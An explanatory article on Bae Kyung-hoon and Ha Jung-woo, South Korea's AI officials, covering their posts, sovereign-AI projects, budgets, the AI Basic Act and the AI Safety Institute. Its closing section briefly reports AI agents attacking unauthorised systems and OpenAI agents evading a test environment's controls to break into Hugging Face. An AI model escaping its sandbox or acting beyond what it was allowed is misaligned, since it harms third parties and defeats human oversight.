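# Bae Kyung-hoon and Ha Jung-woo: two company AI executives in South Korea's government

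## Who are Bae Kyung-hoon and Ha Jung-woo, and what offices have they held?

Bae Kyung-hoon and Ha Jung-woo are South Korean AI researchers who ran AI laboratories at two large companies, LG and Naver, before President Lee Jae-myung brought both into government in mid-2025. Bae became Minister of Science and ICT and later a deputy prime minister as well. Ha became the first senior presidential secretary for AI. He resigned in April 2026 to run for parliament, lost narrowly, and returned four months later as standing (full-time) vice chairman of the National AI Strategy Council. Between them, they have done the work of all three posts from which the government directs AI policy.

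Lee, of the Democratic Party, took office in June 2025 after his predecessor, Yoon Suk Yeol, was impeached and removed. The Japan Science and Technology Agency's *韓国李政権の科学技術政策* (2026), a survey of the new government's science policy, identifies AI, basic research and researcher training as the areas where Lee differs most visibly from Yoon. Lee's most prominent promise is to make South Korea one of the world's top three AI powers, a goal Korean newspapers call "G3". Before Lee appointed them, Bae and Ha had both argued publicly that the country needs its own AI models, which Ha calls sovereign AI.

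### The three bodies

The Ministry of Science and ICT runs the programmes. *"李 정부 AI 라인 공백 끝났다"…배경훈·하정우·이해민 '3각축' 재가동 기대* (장, 2026), an article on the news site ZDNet Korea, reports that these include the project to build Korean foundation models (large models trained on broad data and adaptable to many tasks), the supply of graphics processors, a National AI Computing Center, research funding, and the spread of AI into industry and public services. Much of that last item is outside the ministry's control. Online government services need the interior ministry, factories need the industry ministry and the firms themselves, and regional projects need local governments, which is why there are two coordinating bodies.

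One of them is the office of senior secretary for AI and future planning, inside the presidential office. Lee created the post for Ha, and according to The Korea Times (2025) no earlier presidential office had a senior secretary in charge of AI investment and policy. The holder reports to the president's chief of staff for policy. The post covers more than AI. 정 (2026), in *AI미래기획수석은 'AI 수석'만이 아니다*, lists four secretaries under it, for national AI policy, science and technology research, population, and climate, environment and energy. 정 complains that people have come to treat the other three as if they existed for the sake of AI.

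The other is the National AI Strategy Council, launched in September 2025. The president chairs it, and its members include ministers and experts from outside government. A steering committee that meets every two weeks does most of its routine work. *배경훈 부총리, 국가AI전략위도 이끈다…컨트롤타워 공백 차단* (이, 2026) describes one such meeting in May 2026. The committee reviewed what each ministry had done in the first quarter under the national AI action plan, which the full council had adopted on 25 February. It also checked the ministries' plans for new AI spending in 2027 for duplication and discussed a common framework for the AI bills coming from every sector.

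The council has two ways to put pressure on a ministry that ignores it, according to Ha's press conference answers in 최 and 안 (2026), *하정우 "프론티어 AI, 우리 스스로 만들어야⋯독파모 방식도 재검토*. The government's annual performance review of ministries now includes a score for AI, and the council can give its opinion on AI items in the budget. The budget ministry still draws up the budget. The council's powers are real but fairly weak, and it depends on other people's programmes to get anything built.

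### Two careers in company research

Bae was born in Seoul in 1976 and came to AI through computer vision, the branch that deals with images. He earned a bachelor's degree in electronic engineering at Kwangwoon University in Seoul, followed by a master's and a doctorate in computer vision there. He also holds an MBA from Columbia Southern University in the United States. BMBWF's *Minister of Science and ICT* (2026), the Austrian science ministry's copy of his official CV, gives the fullest list of his jobs. He started in 2006 as a research engineer at Samsung Thales, a joint venture between a Samsung company and the French group Thales, and moved to the telecoms company SK Telecom in 2011. In 2016 he joined LG's economic research institute. He became head of AI technology at LG Uplus, the group's telecoms arm, in 2018, and vice president for AI at LG Sciencepark, its research campus, in 2019.

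In December 2020 Bae became the first head of LG AI Research, the group's central AI laboratory, where he was responsible for several versions of EXAONE, LG's large language model. *"AI Twin Engines" Ha Jungwoo and Bae Kyunghoon*, a June 2025 profile in The Asia Business Daily, reports two marks of recognition: a state decoration in 2023 for bringing very large AI models to market, and EXAONE's place on a Stanford institute's list of 20 noteworthy AI models worldwide in April 2025. The listing is evidence that LG's laboratory had gained notice abroad, but it doesn't show that EXAONE matched the best American or Chinese models.

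Ha was born in Busan in 1977 and earned all three of his degrees in computer science at Seoul National University. He then spent nine years as a research leader at Naver, the country's largest internet company, where he headed the AI laboratory at Naver Cloud, the group's cloud-computing arm, and later its AI Innovation Center. The Korea Times credits him with leading the development and commercial launch of HyperCLOVA X, Naver's flagship language model, built chiefly for Korean, so his job, like Bae's, involved both running research and selling the result.

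Both men already had government experience. Ha had led the team for large-scale public AI on a presidential committee for digital government. Bae became a director of the state agency for promoting the IT industry in 2023 and a member of the National AI Committee in 2024, when Yoon was still president, so Lee was not simply rewarding his own side. In 2025 Bae also chaired the AI policy committee of the software industry's trade association. Ha had campaigned with a coalition of science and technology groups for a separate ministry of AI and digital innovation, but Lee instead enlarged the science ministry and put Bae in charge of it.

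### Into office, June to October 2025

Lee appointed Ha on Sunday, 15 June 2025, less than two weeks after taking office. Bae's entry took a month because ministers, unlike senior secretaries, need a parliamentary hearing. Lee nominated him on Monday, 23 June, the date given in Ahn's *President Lee turns to technocrats as South Korea pushes for AI leadership* (2025), though The Asia Business Daily's *President Lee Approves Appointment of Bae Kyunghoon as Science Minister* (2025) puts the announcement a day earlier. The National Assembly's science committee questioned Bae on 14 July and adopted its report the next day with votes from both main camps. The presidential office announced Lee's approval on 16 July, making Bae the first of 19 ministerial nominees to be approved, and he was inaugurated the next day.

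On 30 September the cabinet approved an amended Government Organization Act, and on 1 October Bae also became deputy prime minister for science and technology, a position that had not existed for 17 years. MLex's *South Korea's science ministry upgraded to lead government AI policy* (2025) reports that the ministry became one of two at deputy prime minister level, alongside the finance ministry, and gained authority to direct other government bodies on AI policy. It also got a new AI Policy Office and a standing council of ministers for science, technology and AI. On 2 October Bae met the prime minister and the deputy prime minister for the economy at the first of a new series of small meetings. The three were expected to be the permanent members, according to The Asia Business Daily's *In Line with the Lee Jaemyung Administration's AI Strategy* (2025).

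The Asia Business Daily's *Elevation Alone Is Not Enough* (2025) warned that the new deputy prime minister could end up a figurehead without stronger powers of coordination, and called for a fast track for ministers' meetings and a contingency fund. Korean ministries guard their programmes, so a formal right to direct them depends in practice on how strongly the president backs the person using it.

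### The by-election and the empty chairs

On 29 April 2026 Ha resigned to stand for the Democratic Party in a parliamentary by-election in Buk-A district in Busan, his home city. The party was worried about Han Dong-hoon, a former justice minister who was running as an independent. He had once led the conservative People Power Party, which expelled him in January and fielded its own candidate. Jane Han (2026) reports in *Han stages comeback with Busan parliamentary by-election victory* that Democratic Party leaders asked Ha repeatedly before he agreed, and that the presidential office had been reluctant to let him go. Ha led the early polls, but Han Dong-hoon won the 3 June vote by 1,392 votes, with 42.96% (35,056 votes) to Ha's 41.26% (33,664), according to election commission figures in NewsTomato's *한동훈, 부산 북갑 당선…"북구 발전·보수 재건 완수할 것"* (2026). The People Power Party's candidate came third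 with 15.76%.

On 6 May Im Mun-yeong, the council's standing vice chairman, also left to run for Ha's party in another by-election, which he won. The government had lost two of its three senior AI officials to the campaign within eight days. ZDNet Korea reported on 8 May that a planned meeting between the council and Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, had fallen through after Im left.

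Bae filled part of the gap on 14 May, when the council announced that he, already a part-time vice chairman, would also take on the standing vice chairman's duties. It cited his expertise and the need for continuity. He chaired the steering committee that day. The arrangement was practical but odd, because he now ran both the ministry with the largest AI programmes and the council that checks whether ministries have carried out theirs. It lasted three and a half months, during which nobody took over Ha's old post.

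On 17 June, *AI 수석에 AWS 이기혁 내정…李정부 'AI G3' 새 판 짠다* (장, 2026) reported that an executive of Amazon's cloud business in Korea would become senior secretary and that Ha would become minister for small businesses, but neither appointment happened. Two days later, ZDNet Korea reported that Ha would go to the council instead, which he did after another ten weeks.

The hundredth day without a senior secretary was 6 August, according to 박 (2026), *韓 AI 리더십 공백… G3 동력 꺼져간다* ("South Korea's AI leadership vacuum… the drive for the top three is dying out"), an article in the technology daily Electronic Times. People in industry and universities told the paper that the search had stalled so completely that there were no longer even rumours about candidates. They argued that South Korea could not reach third place by standing still while the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and others were pushing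 ahead with government and industry together. The article also mentions earlier criticism of Ha's possible return as a "revolving door" appointment.

It is difficult to measure how much harm the vacancy did. The science ministry's large projects continued, and Ha credited Bae with keeping the council's work moving. But when discussing the council's shortcomings in an interview with 최 and 안, Ha conceded that tasks that needed speed had not advanced enough during the vacancy. Because his own departure had created the vacancy, the admission was awkward for him and counts for more than outsiders' complaints.

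### The division of work since August 2026

On 30 August President Lee filled both posts in a reshuffle that also replaced six ministers but left Bae in place. Ha became standing vice chairman of the council and took office the next day. Lee Hae-min, a lawmaker from the small Rebuilding Korea Party, became senior secretary on 1 September, having worked at Google for many years before promoting the AI Basic Act, the country's general AI law, in parliament. Kang Hoon-sik, the president's chief of staff, said Ha was brought back because of his standing as an expert and his role in setting up the council.

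According to 장, Lee Hae-min settles priorities between ministries, Ha develops long-term strategy with industry and universities, and Bae carries out the projects. A new presidential aide for the largest industrial projects takes on some of the senior secretary's work. On his first day, Ha described the division differently. He called the senior secretary's office a staff organisation and the council an executing one, which would lead large projects that no single ministry could manage alone. But if the council executes projects, its work overlaps with the science ministry's. People in the industry had warned 장 about this overlap the day before Ha's remarks, saying that several bodies would review the same project and decisions would take more steps.

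Ha has since pushed the council further in that direction. 안 (2026) reports in *하정우 "2030년까지 AI 골든타임…정책 연속성·실행력 중요"* that, at the council's first-anniversary event on 8 September, Ha said it would organise its work around projects with definite results rather than standing subcommittees. One such project followed in the winter, when Ha set up a task force on jobs for young people, according to 김 (2026) in *하정우 부위원장 "AI 시대 청년 취업난, 산업 현장서 해법 찾겠다"*. Companies are hiring fewer young people as AI takes over work that new recruits used to do. Ha wants to combine three ministries' schemes for bringing AI into industry with two other ministries' training schemes, in courses of six months or a year that give trainees practical experience in companies. Most of the money would come from programmes that the five ministries already run, so the plan depends on their cooperation.

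On 2 November, Lee Ji-su, a former Samsung Electronics executive, became secretary for national AI policy under Lee Hae-min, replacing Kim Woo-chang, who returned to academia. The three senior posts have not changed hands since the summer. As of early December 2026, Bae is deputy prime minister and Minister of Science and ICT, Ha is standing vice chairman of the National AI Strategy Council, and Lee Hae-min is senior secretary for AI.

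## What do they mean by sovereign AI, and what has the government built?

Sovereign AI is a country's ability to build and run its own AI models with its own technology, data, people and computing, instead of depending on foreign suppliers. South Korea has never fully had this, since its developers train their models mostly on chips from the American company Nvidia. But the idea mattered to the new government from its first weeks. In the MLex news report *South Korea names first presidential AI secretary, signals shift toward sovereign AI*, Lee (2025) expected sovereign AI to play a central role in the drive to make the country a top-three AI power.

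### Culture, exports and power

Ha's former employer, Naver, had long advocated sovereign AI. Two months after he left, Sung Nakho, who headed Naver Cloud's work on very large models, made the company's case in an interview with Asia Business Daily on 11 August 2025. Sung wanted to train a model on Korean street scenes, fashion and K-pop artists so that it would cover the country in depth. The commercial argument was that Naver would build AI systems for countries that didn't want to depend on the United States or on big corporations. It was already working with the governments of Thailand and Saudi Arabia. Sung pointed out that Korean exports of weapons and nuclear power stations had once seemed just as unlikely as AI exports.

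Bae argued for sovereign AI on grounds of national power. Lee Hae-min, then a lawmaker and now senior secretary for AI, asked him about it at his confirmation hearing on 14 July 2025. Financial News' *Candidate for Minister Baek Kyung-hoon* (2025) quotes his answer that without it "we cannot have a weapon in the rapidly changing global hegemony era". He wanted Korea to have sovereign AI that year or the next, in a form anyone in the country could use. He also said that Korea needed to work out quickly how to develop its own AI chips, so he accepted early on that a Korean model trained on American hardware is only partly sovereign.

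The cultural argument depends on foreign models serving Koreans badly. The best evidence for it would be Korean users choosing a Korean model when they also have access to a foreign one. The commercial argument depends on paying customers, who are still scarce in Korea. 김 (2026), in *AI에 9.4조원 쏟는 정부…업계 "국산 AI 구매·활용도 중요*, collected reactions to the 2027 budget from executives and academics, several of whom wanted the state to create the first demand. Ko Byoung-chul, a computer scientist at Keimyung University, said that capable Korean firms struggle to win customers because they have no sales record, and that public bodies should buy from them instead of building their own chatbots.

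The security argument holds only if a foreign government is willing to cut off access to its models and the Korean replacement is good enough to do the same work. The first condition was met in 2026.

### How the argument changed in 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic previewed Claude Mythos. The science ministry's second vice minister, Ryu Je-myung, later said that the government and Korean companies both saw this as the start of a completely different phase of competition. On 29 May Bae said it was time to attempt a frontier model, one whose capabilities match or nearly match the best in the world. According to Asia Business Daily, he told reporters that Korea had developed eight noteworthy models with its existing resources and could go further with more GPUs (graphics processing units, the chips that do most AI training). He also argued that the gap between countries would grow exponentially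 once artificial general intelligence arrived, and that frontier models were the way to reach it.

Two weeks later the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, October 2026) dates the order to 12 June and the models' return to 1 July. On 20 July Bae compared frontier models to nuclear weapons and predicted that governments would tighten their control over them. He said the United States had already moved from open models towards closed ones and that China might follow.

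Ha used the June export control as his main example on 31 August, at his first press conference as standing vice chairman. He warned that such controls could return at any time (Nam, 2026, *New AI policy chief warns of export control risks*). He argued that countries with poorer access to the best models could fall behind others in what they can do. He didn't mind which programme Korea used, as long as the country kept the ability to make frontier models itself.

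The example is good evidence that Washington can take a model away at short notice, but weaker evidence of lasting danger, because the models became available again after 19 days. The control made the frontier plan easier to defend, but it did not lead to the plan. Bae had made his case in public before the control, and an opposition lawmaker later asked him about a draft budget that the ministry had reportedly sent to the finance authorities on 29 May.

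Justifying sovereign AI on grounds of security, rather than culture and trade, also made it more expensive. A competent model that knows Korea well would satisfy Sung's argument, but Ha's requires one that can replace the best American models. *Gov't to launch security-focused AI model for public sector this year* (Lee, 2026) reports figures Bae gave in July. He said the government was supporting Korean developers with the equivalent of 500 to 735 GPUs, while a model in the class of Mythos would need about 10,000 of Nvidia's new Vera Rubin chips, at a cost of some 3.5 trillion won ($2.4 billion) for the hardware alone.

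### The contest for a national model

The government's first large programme, the national foundation model project, dates from June 2025. The ministry gives teams GPUs, data and help with labour costs, and they build models with locally developed technology. It evaluates the teams roughly every six months and drops the weakest until two are left, and it will support those two until the end of 2027. According to *정부, 4.7조 '프론티어 AI' 12월 공모…내년 2월 출자 대상 뽑는다* (이, 2026), the goal is to reach at least 95% of the performance of the latest global models from the previous six months.

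The contest started with five teams, led by LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Naver Cloud, NC AI and the start-up Upstage. The ministry had planned to drop one team in December 2025, but after the first evaluation, in January 2026, it dropped two, Naver Cloud and NC AI, amid a dispute over the contest's fairness. It then held an extra selection to fill a place, and another start-up, Motif Technologies, joined.

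Ryu announced the second result on 18 August 2026. LG AI Research, SK Telecom and Upstage advanced, and Motif was eliminated. *LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage survive next cut* (Lee, 2026) gives the scores that the ministry released.

| Part of the evaluation | Maximum points | Average of the four teams | Gap between best and worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks | 40 | 22.5 | 4.0 |
| Expert assessment | 35 | 28.8 | 2.4 |
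| User assessment | 25 | 17.6 | 5.0 |

The models scored lowest on the benchmarks, the least subjective part of the evaluation. The teams averaged 56% of the available points there, compared with 82% from the experts. A different team led in each category, and the ministry did not publish individual rankings. The ministry praised LG's model for reliability and risk management, SK Telecom's for mathematics, Korean and large-scale commercial use, and Upstage's for its links with the web portal Daum and with FuriosaAI, a Korean chip designer.

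Motif's elimination was the strangest part of the result. By the ministry's own account, its Motif 3 model scored 47 on the Intelligence Index of Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, which placed it tenth in the world and first among models from outside the United States and China. Ryu explained that Motif had done less well on usability and applicability. That is a reasonable ground for elimination if the aim is to get industry to adopt Korean models, but a poor one if it is to catch up with the frontier. The project had both aims from the start, and the ministry had never settled which came first. Bae himself said that month that the evaluation system was "lagging behind global standards".

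The third round began in September and runs to the end of January 2027. The ministry will choose the two finalists in mid-February, though it had earlier planned to choose them by the end of 2026. In October officials were still discussing the criteria with the three teams. Each team now has about 1,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips, up from about 768 in the first half of 2026. Under the original plan, the finalists would keep that level of support throughout 2027.

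### Who will use the winners?

Lee Seong-yeob, a professor at Korea University, expects companies and public bodies to abandon the two winning models as soon as a Korean frontier model exists. He asked whether the contest needs to continue (Lee, 2026, *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project*). By late September, Korean media were reporting that the ministry might cancel the final evaluation.

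Bae replied on Facebook on 29 September that the third round would go ahead. He wrote that industry doesn't need a massive frontier model for every job, and that a smaller one can be better once a firm weighs cost, speed, security and specialisation. His argument is sound for factories and offices, but in making it he conceded that the project's models are no longer meant to compete with the best in the world, which was the point of the 95% target.

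On 31 August Ha said the government should review whether the programme was true to its original purpose and still viable, and he offered the council's experts to help fix it. He was open to replacing it with a new frontier project, whereas Bae has insisted on running both.

Han Dong-hoon, the independent lawmaker who had beaten Ha in Busan in June, attacked the government's explanation that the world had changed. He wrote that American and Chinese AI was already advancing when the project began, and that "what was lacking was our strategy" (Nam, 2026, *Korea's national AI model project adrift as government questions own blueprint*). Han had an electoral interest in saying so, but he has a point. A target set at 95% of the newest models' performance rises whenever they improve, so the ministry should have expected this problem when it chose the target.

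The largest planned use of Korean models is "AI for All", a service meant to give every citizen a free chatbot and AI agents. Bae promised it for the end of 2026. In late August the ministry chose three consortia to run it, led by Kakao, SK Telecom and KT. The 2027 budget proposal included 250 billion won for the service, which the ministry estimates is enough to rent about 2,000 B200 chips and handle 10 million users a day. If people choose the service over ChatGPT, that will be the first real evidence for the cultural argument.

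### Chips, a computing centre and a security model

The government's computing plans have grown much faster than the supply of chips to its contestants. It first pledged 50,000 GPUs, then raised the target to 260,000 by 2030. Bae repeated the larger figure on 29 May and said companies were discussing investments that would exceed it. He also said construction of the National AI Computing Center would begin in the second half of 2026. That is too late for the centre to have helped train the models in the first two rounds, which were trained on batches of a few hundred chips per team.

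The security-focused model has a nearer deadline. In his July press conference Bae proposed training existing Korean models further on security data and examples of software vulnerabilities, so that they could find weaknesses in computer systems. The public sector would get the result before the end of 2026, and the government would then consider private use. The Korea Herald's *Naver Cloud selected for govt.-backed cybersecurity AI model project* (2026) reports that on 3 September a consortium led by Naver Cloud won a government project to build a foundation model for cybersecurity. This looks like the same plan. If so, the developers had less than four months from selection to first use. That schedule is tight but possible, because adapting an existing model takes much less time than training a new one.

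### The 4.7 trillion won frontier project

The cabinet approved the 2027 budget proposal on 1 September. It gave the science ministry 9.42 trillion won for AI, 84% more than in 2026. 서 (2026), in *[2027 예산안] 과기정통부 내년 AI에 9.4조 투입…'베라루빈' 1만장 확보에 3.85조*, lists the items that make up the frontier AI project:

- 3.85 trillion won for 10,000 chips of the Vera Rubin class
- 800 billion won for about a trillion tokens (small units of text) of high-quality training data
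- 25 billion won for training specialists

They add up to 4.675 trillion won, which is probably why officials and newspapers give the total as either 4.6 trillion or 4.7 trillion. A week later, The Korea Herald's *Science ministry to inject $3.49 bl for AI model* (2026) reported the plan as a separate project and added Bae's argument that Korea needs such a model to avoid becoming subordinate to other nations.

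The state will invest this money as equity, whereas the older contest gives out support. Companies must match it with private capital, and the public is to share in any returns. Nam (2026), in *Korea to launch $3.5 bil. frontier AI project next year*, reports that Ryu said on 2 October that spreading chips among rivals would not close the gap, and that firms and experts agreed on concentrating them. He also regretted that the older contest had stigmatized the teams it eliminated. One option is to invest through a special purpose company, set up only for this project. The state-owned Korea Development Bank has to screen the investment. 안 (2026), in *류제명 2차관 "독파모 계속될 것⋯프론티어AI도 새롭게 추진" [일문일답]*, reports that Ryu had not yet decided whether to allow foreign investors.

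Bae told the National Assembly on 6 October that the project, the most expensive item in his AI budget, was his own idea. At a second hearing on 23 October, he said that the president had not ordered it and that he had not heard the president's reaction directly. He also described an earlier version, in which the two winners of the foundation model contest would have built the frontier model. The ministry dropped it because going from about 1,000 GPUs per company to more than 10,000 would have looked like favouritism, so it switched to an open call and to equity.

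Park Jeong-ha, a lawmaker from the People Power Party, put the venture at 16 trillion won, with 5 trillion from the state and 11 trillion from business. He warned that setting up a company with that much capital could give a particular group an exclusive privilege, and that firms might feel pressured to invest. He also asked for documents showing who had decided what. Bae replied that some meetings had no minutes, and that the finance authorities objected to releasing the draft budget, though lawmakers could inspect it. 서 (2026), in *[2026 국감] 배경훈 "프론티어 AI, 대통령 지시 아냐…SPC 설립도 미확정* reports the exchange. An open call addresses the charge of favouritism better than the earlier plan would have, but it doesn't resolve the problem of the missing minutes.

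On 2 December the National Assembly passed the budget. The parties disagreed most over the Future Response Fund, a new long-term investment fund that is to finance the project, and cut its planned spending from 45.4 trillion won to 39 trillion, according to 박 (2026), in *'사상 최대' 825조원 내년 예산안 국회 통과…정부안보다 4.1조 순증*. The ministry's AI budget stayed at 9.4 trillion won. 박 (2026), in *과기정통부 내년 예산 29.7조 확정...AI에 9.4조 투입*, reports that 4.6 trillion of it will pay for GPUs, data and talent to start work on the top-level model. The project now has its public money, but it does not yet have a chosen company, a settled structure or any of the private capital.

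The ministry planned to call for applicants as soon as the budget passed, make its investment choices in February 2027 at the earliest and start development in March. The call would come about two months before the contest's final result. An expert who sat on the contest's evaluation panel told 이 that this was bound to confuse the companies taking part. The two finalists will not enter the frontier project automatically. Ryu was considering giving them some advantage but did not want it to distort the choice, and he promised a fair chance to companies that had not entered the contest. Academics worry about those outside the project, and Ko wants the ministry to publish its rules for sharing out GPUs early and to reserve some for small firms and university laboratories.

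### How far behind the frontier?

Bae says Korea ranks third in the world, and Motif's score supports him if the ranking is by country. But in August nine American and Chinese models were ahead of Motif's, the best Korean model, and the ministry has since dropped Motif. At the time, Ryu said the contestants had narrowed the gap with the world's best models since the first round. Six weeks later, he told reporters that Korea could not compete without far more investment.

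The leading models have improved since August. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, released on 9 November, scored a record 174 on an index that combines many benchmarks, according to *The Epoch Brief* (Epoch AI, November 2026). The previous best, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, scored 169. The ministry's published scores for the Korean models predate Fable 5.2 and come from a different index, so they don't measure today's gap exactly. The gap has probably widened, since the three remaining teams still have about 1,000 chips each.

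Ryu no longer aims to match the American leaders, a goal he called unrealistic. He also called the 95% standard vague. He said that 5 trillion won of public money, with matching private investment, could bring Korea close to China's best open models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. Three weeks after he spoke, the Chinese company Moonshot raised that target by releasing Kimi K3.1 Pro, which by 3 December led the open models on an Artificial Analysis index, according to Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026). Choi Kyoung-jin of Gachon University has asked the ministry to say what it wants to achieve and by when, because "today's frontier and next year's frontier are different."

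Ryu's goal is more honest than the old one, but it doesn't fit well with the security argument. If Korea lost access to American models tomorrow, it could download a Chinese model about as good as the one he hopes for, and nobody could take that copy back. A Korean model at that level is worth 4.7 trillion won only if China stops releasing its best work, as Bae fears, or if Korean ministries and defence firms cannot trust a Chinese model with their systems. Both are plausible, but neither Bae nor Ha has yet justified the project that way.

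## What have they said and done about AI safety and regulation?

Ha opposed a general AI law before he joined the government, which now applies one. In August 2024, while parliament was still working on the bill, he was running AI development at Naver. MLex's *South Korea fears losing race for AI leadership, Naver's AI expert says* (2024) reports that he advised lawmakers to pass narrower laws to promote the industry and educate users, rather than spend time on one general act. The advice suited Naver, which would have to comply with a general law, though the company had just adopted safety rules of its own.

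Naver's *AI Safety Framework*, published in June 2024, commits the company to evaluating its most capable models every three months, or sooner if performance has grown sixfold. It covers loss of human control over AI systems and misuse of them. Ha headed the Future AI Center, which Naver had set up that year for AI safety work. LG AI Research, then led by Bae, adopted ethics principles in 2022 that list humanity, fairness, safety, accountability and transparency as its values. It later added an ethical impact assessment for its research projects. Naver's rules are more specific about dangerous capabilities. Both sets of rules were voluntary, and each company judged its own compliance.

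### The AI Basic Act

Parliament passed the AI Basic Act in December 2024. It took effect on 22 January 2026, so Bae had to apply it as minister. The legal column *우리 회사 'AI 지도' 그려야* (이, 2026) and an explainer by the news agency Newsis set out the Act's main duties.

| Kind of AI | When the duty applies | What the company must do |
|---|---|---|
| High-impact | The system could seriously affect life, safety or basic rights, for example in medicine, energy, transport, hiring or lending | Tell users in advance, plan for risks and keep a person in oversight |
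| Generative | The system produces text, images, sound or video | Tell users in advance and label the output, more clearly if it could pass for real |
| Very large models | Training took at least 10²⁶ computing operations, the technology is state of the art, and the system could gravely endanger basic rights | Identify, assess and reduce risks, and monitor them continuously |

A very large model has to meet all three conditions before its developer owes anything extra. The Act exempts national defence and security altogether.

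The maximum fine is 30 million won (about $20,000), which is trivial for LG or Naver. Bae's ministry also announced a grace period of at least a year, so the earliest fines would come in January 2027. The grace period is the clearest evidence of how strictly he wants to apply the law. Financial News' *Bae Kyung-hoon, Minister of Science and ICT, Inaugurated* (2025) reports that he promised "a safety and trust foundation for AI" in his inaugural address in July 2025, but most of the speech was about infrastructure, industry and research.

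So far, enforcement has mostly consisted of answering questions. By late September the ministry's support desk had received 461 online queries, including 212 about transparency and 117 about what counts as high-impact, according to the Electronic Times. Companies may label AI output with an invisible, machine-readable mark, but they must then also tell the user at least once, in text or speech, that AI made it. Critics say this makes the invisible mark pointless. Sun Ji-won, a law professor at Hanyang University, thinks "significant impact" can mean different things to different people and wants binding law, rather than ministry notices, to define it.

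A Startup Alliance survey of 101 AI start-ups in late 2025 found that only 2% had a plan for complying with the Act. Big business has complained too. The Federation of Korean Industries asked for 19 changes in October 2026, according to the newspaper Busan Ilbo. It objected that AI used only inside a company faces the same rules as services for customers. But 이, a lawyer who advises companies on the Act, says that a firm does not fall under it just because its staff summarise internal documents with AI. The complaint about unclear rules is fair if the country's main business lobby and a specialist lawyer read the Act's scope so differently, whichever of them is right.

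Civil-society groups object that the Act is too weak. Minbyun, an association of progressive lawyers, argued that the "users" the Act protects are largely the hospitals, banks and public bodies that buy AI, and that it gives little protection to the patients or loan applicants whom AI is used to assess. In November 2026 ZDNet Korea reported criticism that the law has no adequate procedure for assigning blame and compensating victims when an AI agent acts on its own and causes harm.

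Bae's ministry has responded more fully to companies than to the other critics. In September it was revising its guideline on high-impact AI to make the criteria and companies' duties more specific, according to Seoul Shinmun. Amendments in force since 21 July require public bodies to consider AI products first and provide help for people who have difficulty using AI. Lawmakers have proposed stricter rules. *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건* (안, 2026) counts nine amendment bills in six weeks of summer 2026. One opposition bill would let the state designate and manage models that threaten national security or public safety. A ruling-party bill would make companies specify in advance what an AI agent is allowed to do. A third bill would treat AI that assigns work or manages staff as high-impact.

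On 6 November the National AI Strategy Council, with Ha chairing, adopted a common policy for bills mentioning AI. Lawmakers had proposed 477 of them in about 29 months, compared with 170 in the previous parliament's four years. Under the policy, ministries should amend the AI Basic Act or other existing laws before writing new ones, and should clarify companies' duties instead of adding to them (김, 2026, *AI 입법, 기존 법률 개정 우선…국가AI전략위 3차 전체회의서 확정*). The policy makes exceptions for defence and security, and for misuse that endangers lives or rights in ways current law can't handle.

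Ha told the meeting that the AI Basic Act should be at the centre of all AI legislation. Two years earlier, in 2024, he hadn't wanted such an act. This is only a partial reversal, because a general law that absorbs new bills and adds few duties gives companies much of what he was asking for then.

### An institute with six testers

The AI Safety Institute tests models for dangerous abilities, such as helping with cyberattacks or biological weapons. It opened in November 2024, under President Yoon, as part of a state-funded electronics research institute. It has tested the models in the national foundation model project and helped check AI systems for the company Kakao and the National Assembly before the systems went into use. The science ministry announced an agreement on high-risk AI that the institute signed with OpenAI in June 2026. That month the institute also decided to start publishing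 test results that it had kept private since its launch.

The institute has very few resources. Lee Jeong-heon, a lawmaker from the ruling Democratic Party, obtained the figures from the ministry and the institute, and 김 (2026), in *AI 위험 검증 강화하는 주요국…韓 안전 평가 인력 6명뿐*, compares them with those of other countries. Six of the evaluation office's seven staff test models, and the other works on law and standards. They have five GPU servers, two of them rented. Lee's office says this isn't enough to test models with trillions of parameters properly. The institute's 2026 budget is 8.9 billion won, compared with about 23.2 billion for its American equivalent and about 121.6 billion for the British one, which also has more than 100 technical staff. Lee wants to amend the AI Basic Act so that the institute controls its own budget and hiring.

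Money would not solve all of the institute's problems. Its director, Kim Myung-joo, told ZDNet Korea in November 2026 that it cannot approve or stop a release, but supplies evidence for companies and the government to decide. It also has no guaranteed access to new models before launch. Kim said companies don't invite the institute in just because it wants to test something, so Korea will have to secure access through diplomacy and law. He has asked the government for a sealed test facility that Korean companies could share, and plans a public portal for reporting harm, possibly in early 2027.

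### Bae's case for "speed responsibility"

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier". Lee Seong-yeop of Korea University writes in *AI 속도조절의 필요성과 실현가능성* (2026), an Electronic Times column, that Amodei gave two reasons for slowing down: AI is beginning to speed up its own development, and AI agents had attacked computer systems nobody told them to attack. Elon Musk and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind supported Amodei the same day, while Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang were opposed or sceptical. According to Newsis, Amodei proposed checkpoints rather than a halt, with outsiders evaluating a model each time AI reached a certain level of ability.

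Bae answered four days later in a social media post. He wrote in the title that AI needs "speed responsibility" instead of speed control. He accepted that the investment race, the use of data and the unpredictable risks of high-impact AI are serious problems, but wrote that Korea has no room to slow down.

His first premise is that slowing down is completely different for a leader than for a follower, which still has to catch up and create new markets. This limited point is correct, since a follower that slows alone may never catch up, while a leader would give up some of its lead.

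He then argued that falling behind in frontier AI is harmful because the gap can spread from technology to industry, the economy and security. The American export control of June 2026 gives some support to his point about security. But the harm of falling behind justifies moving fast only if doing so will close the gap, and Bae's own vice minister has called matching the American leaders in AI unrealistic.

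The last premise is that safeguards must speed up as well. Bae compared research and industrial use to an accelerator that Korea should press boldly, and safety to brakes that have to work. In 김's fuller account of the post, Bae lists deepfakes, cyberattacks, loss of privacy and changes to jobs as dangers. Those dangers are real, but they mostly come from people using AI. Bae hardly touched on what Amodei was warning about, which was AI that its developers fail to control.

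Park Ji-hwan, who heads the AI reliability company ThinkforBL, suggested to Kim that speed and safety are both possible if research continues and society's use of the results is decided separately. That rule is sensible for products, but it wouldn't have prevented the incident in July 2026 when OpenAI's agents got around the controls of a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. That happened during testing, before public use was in question.

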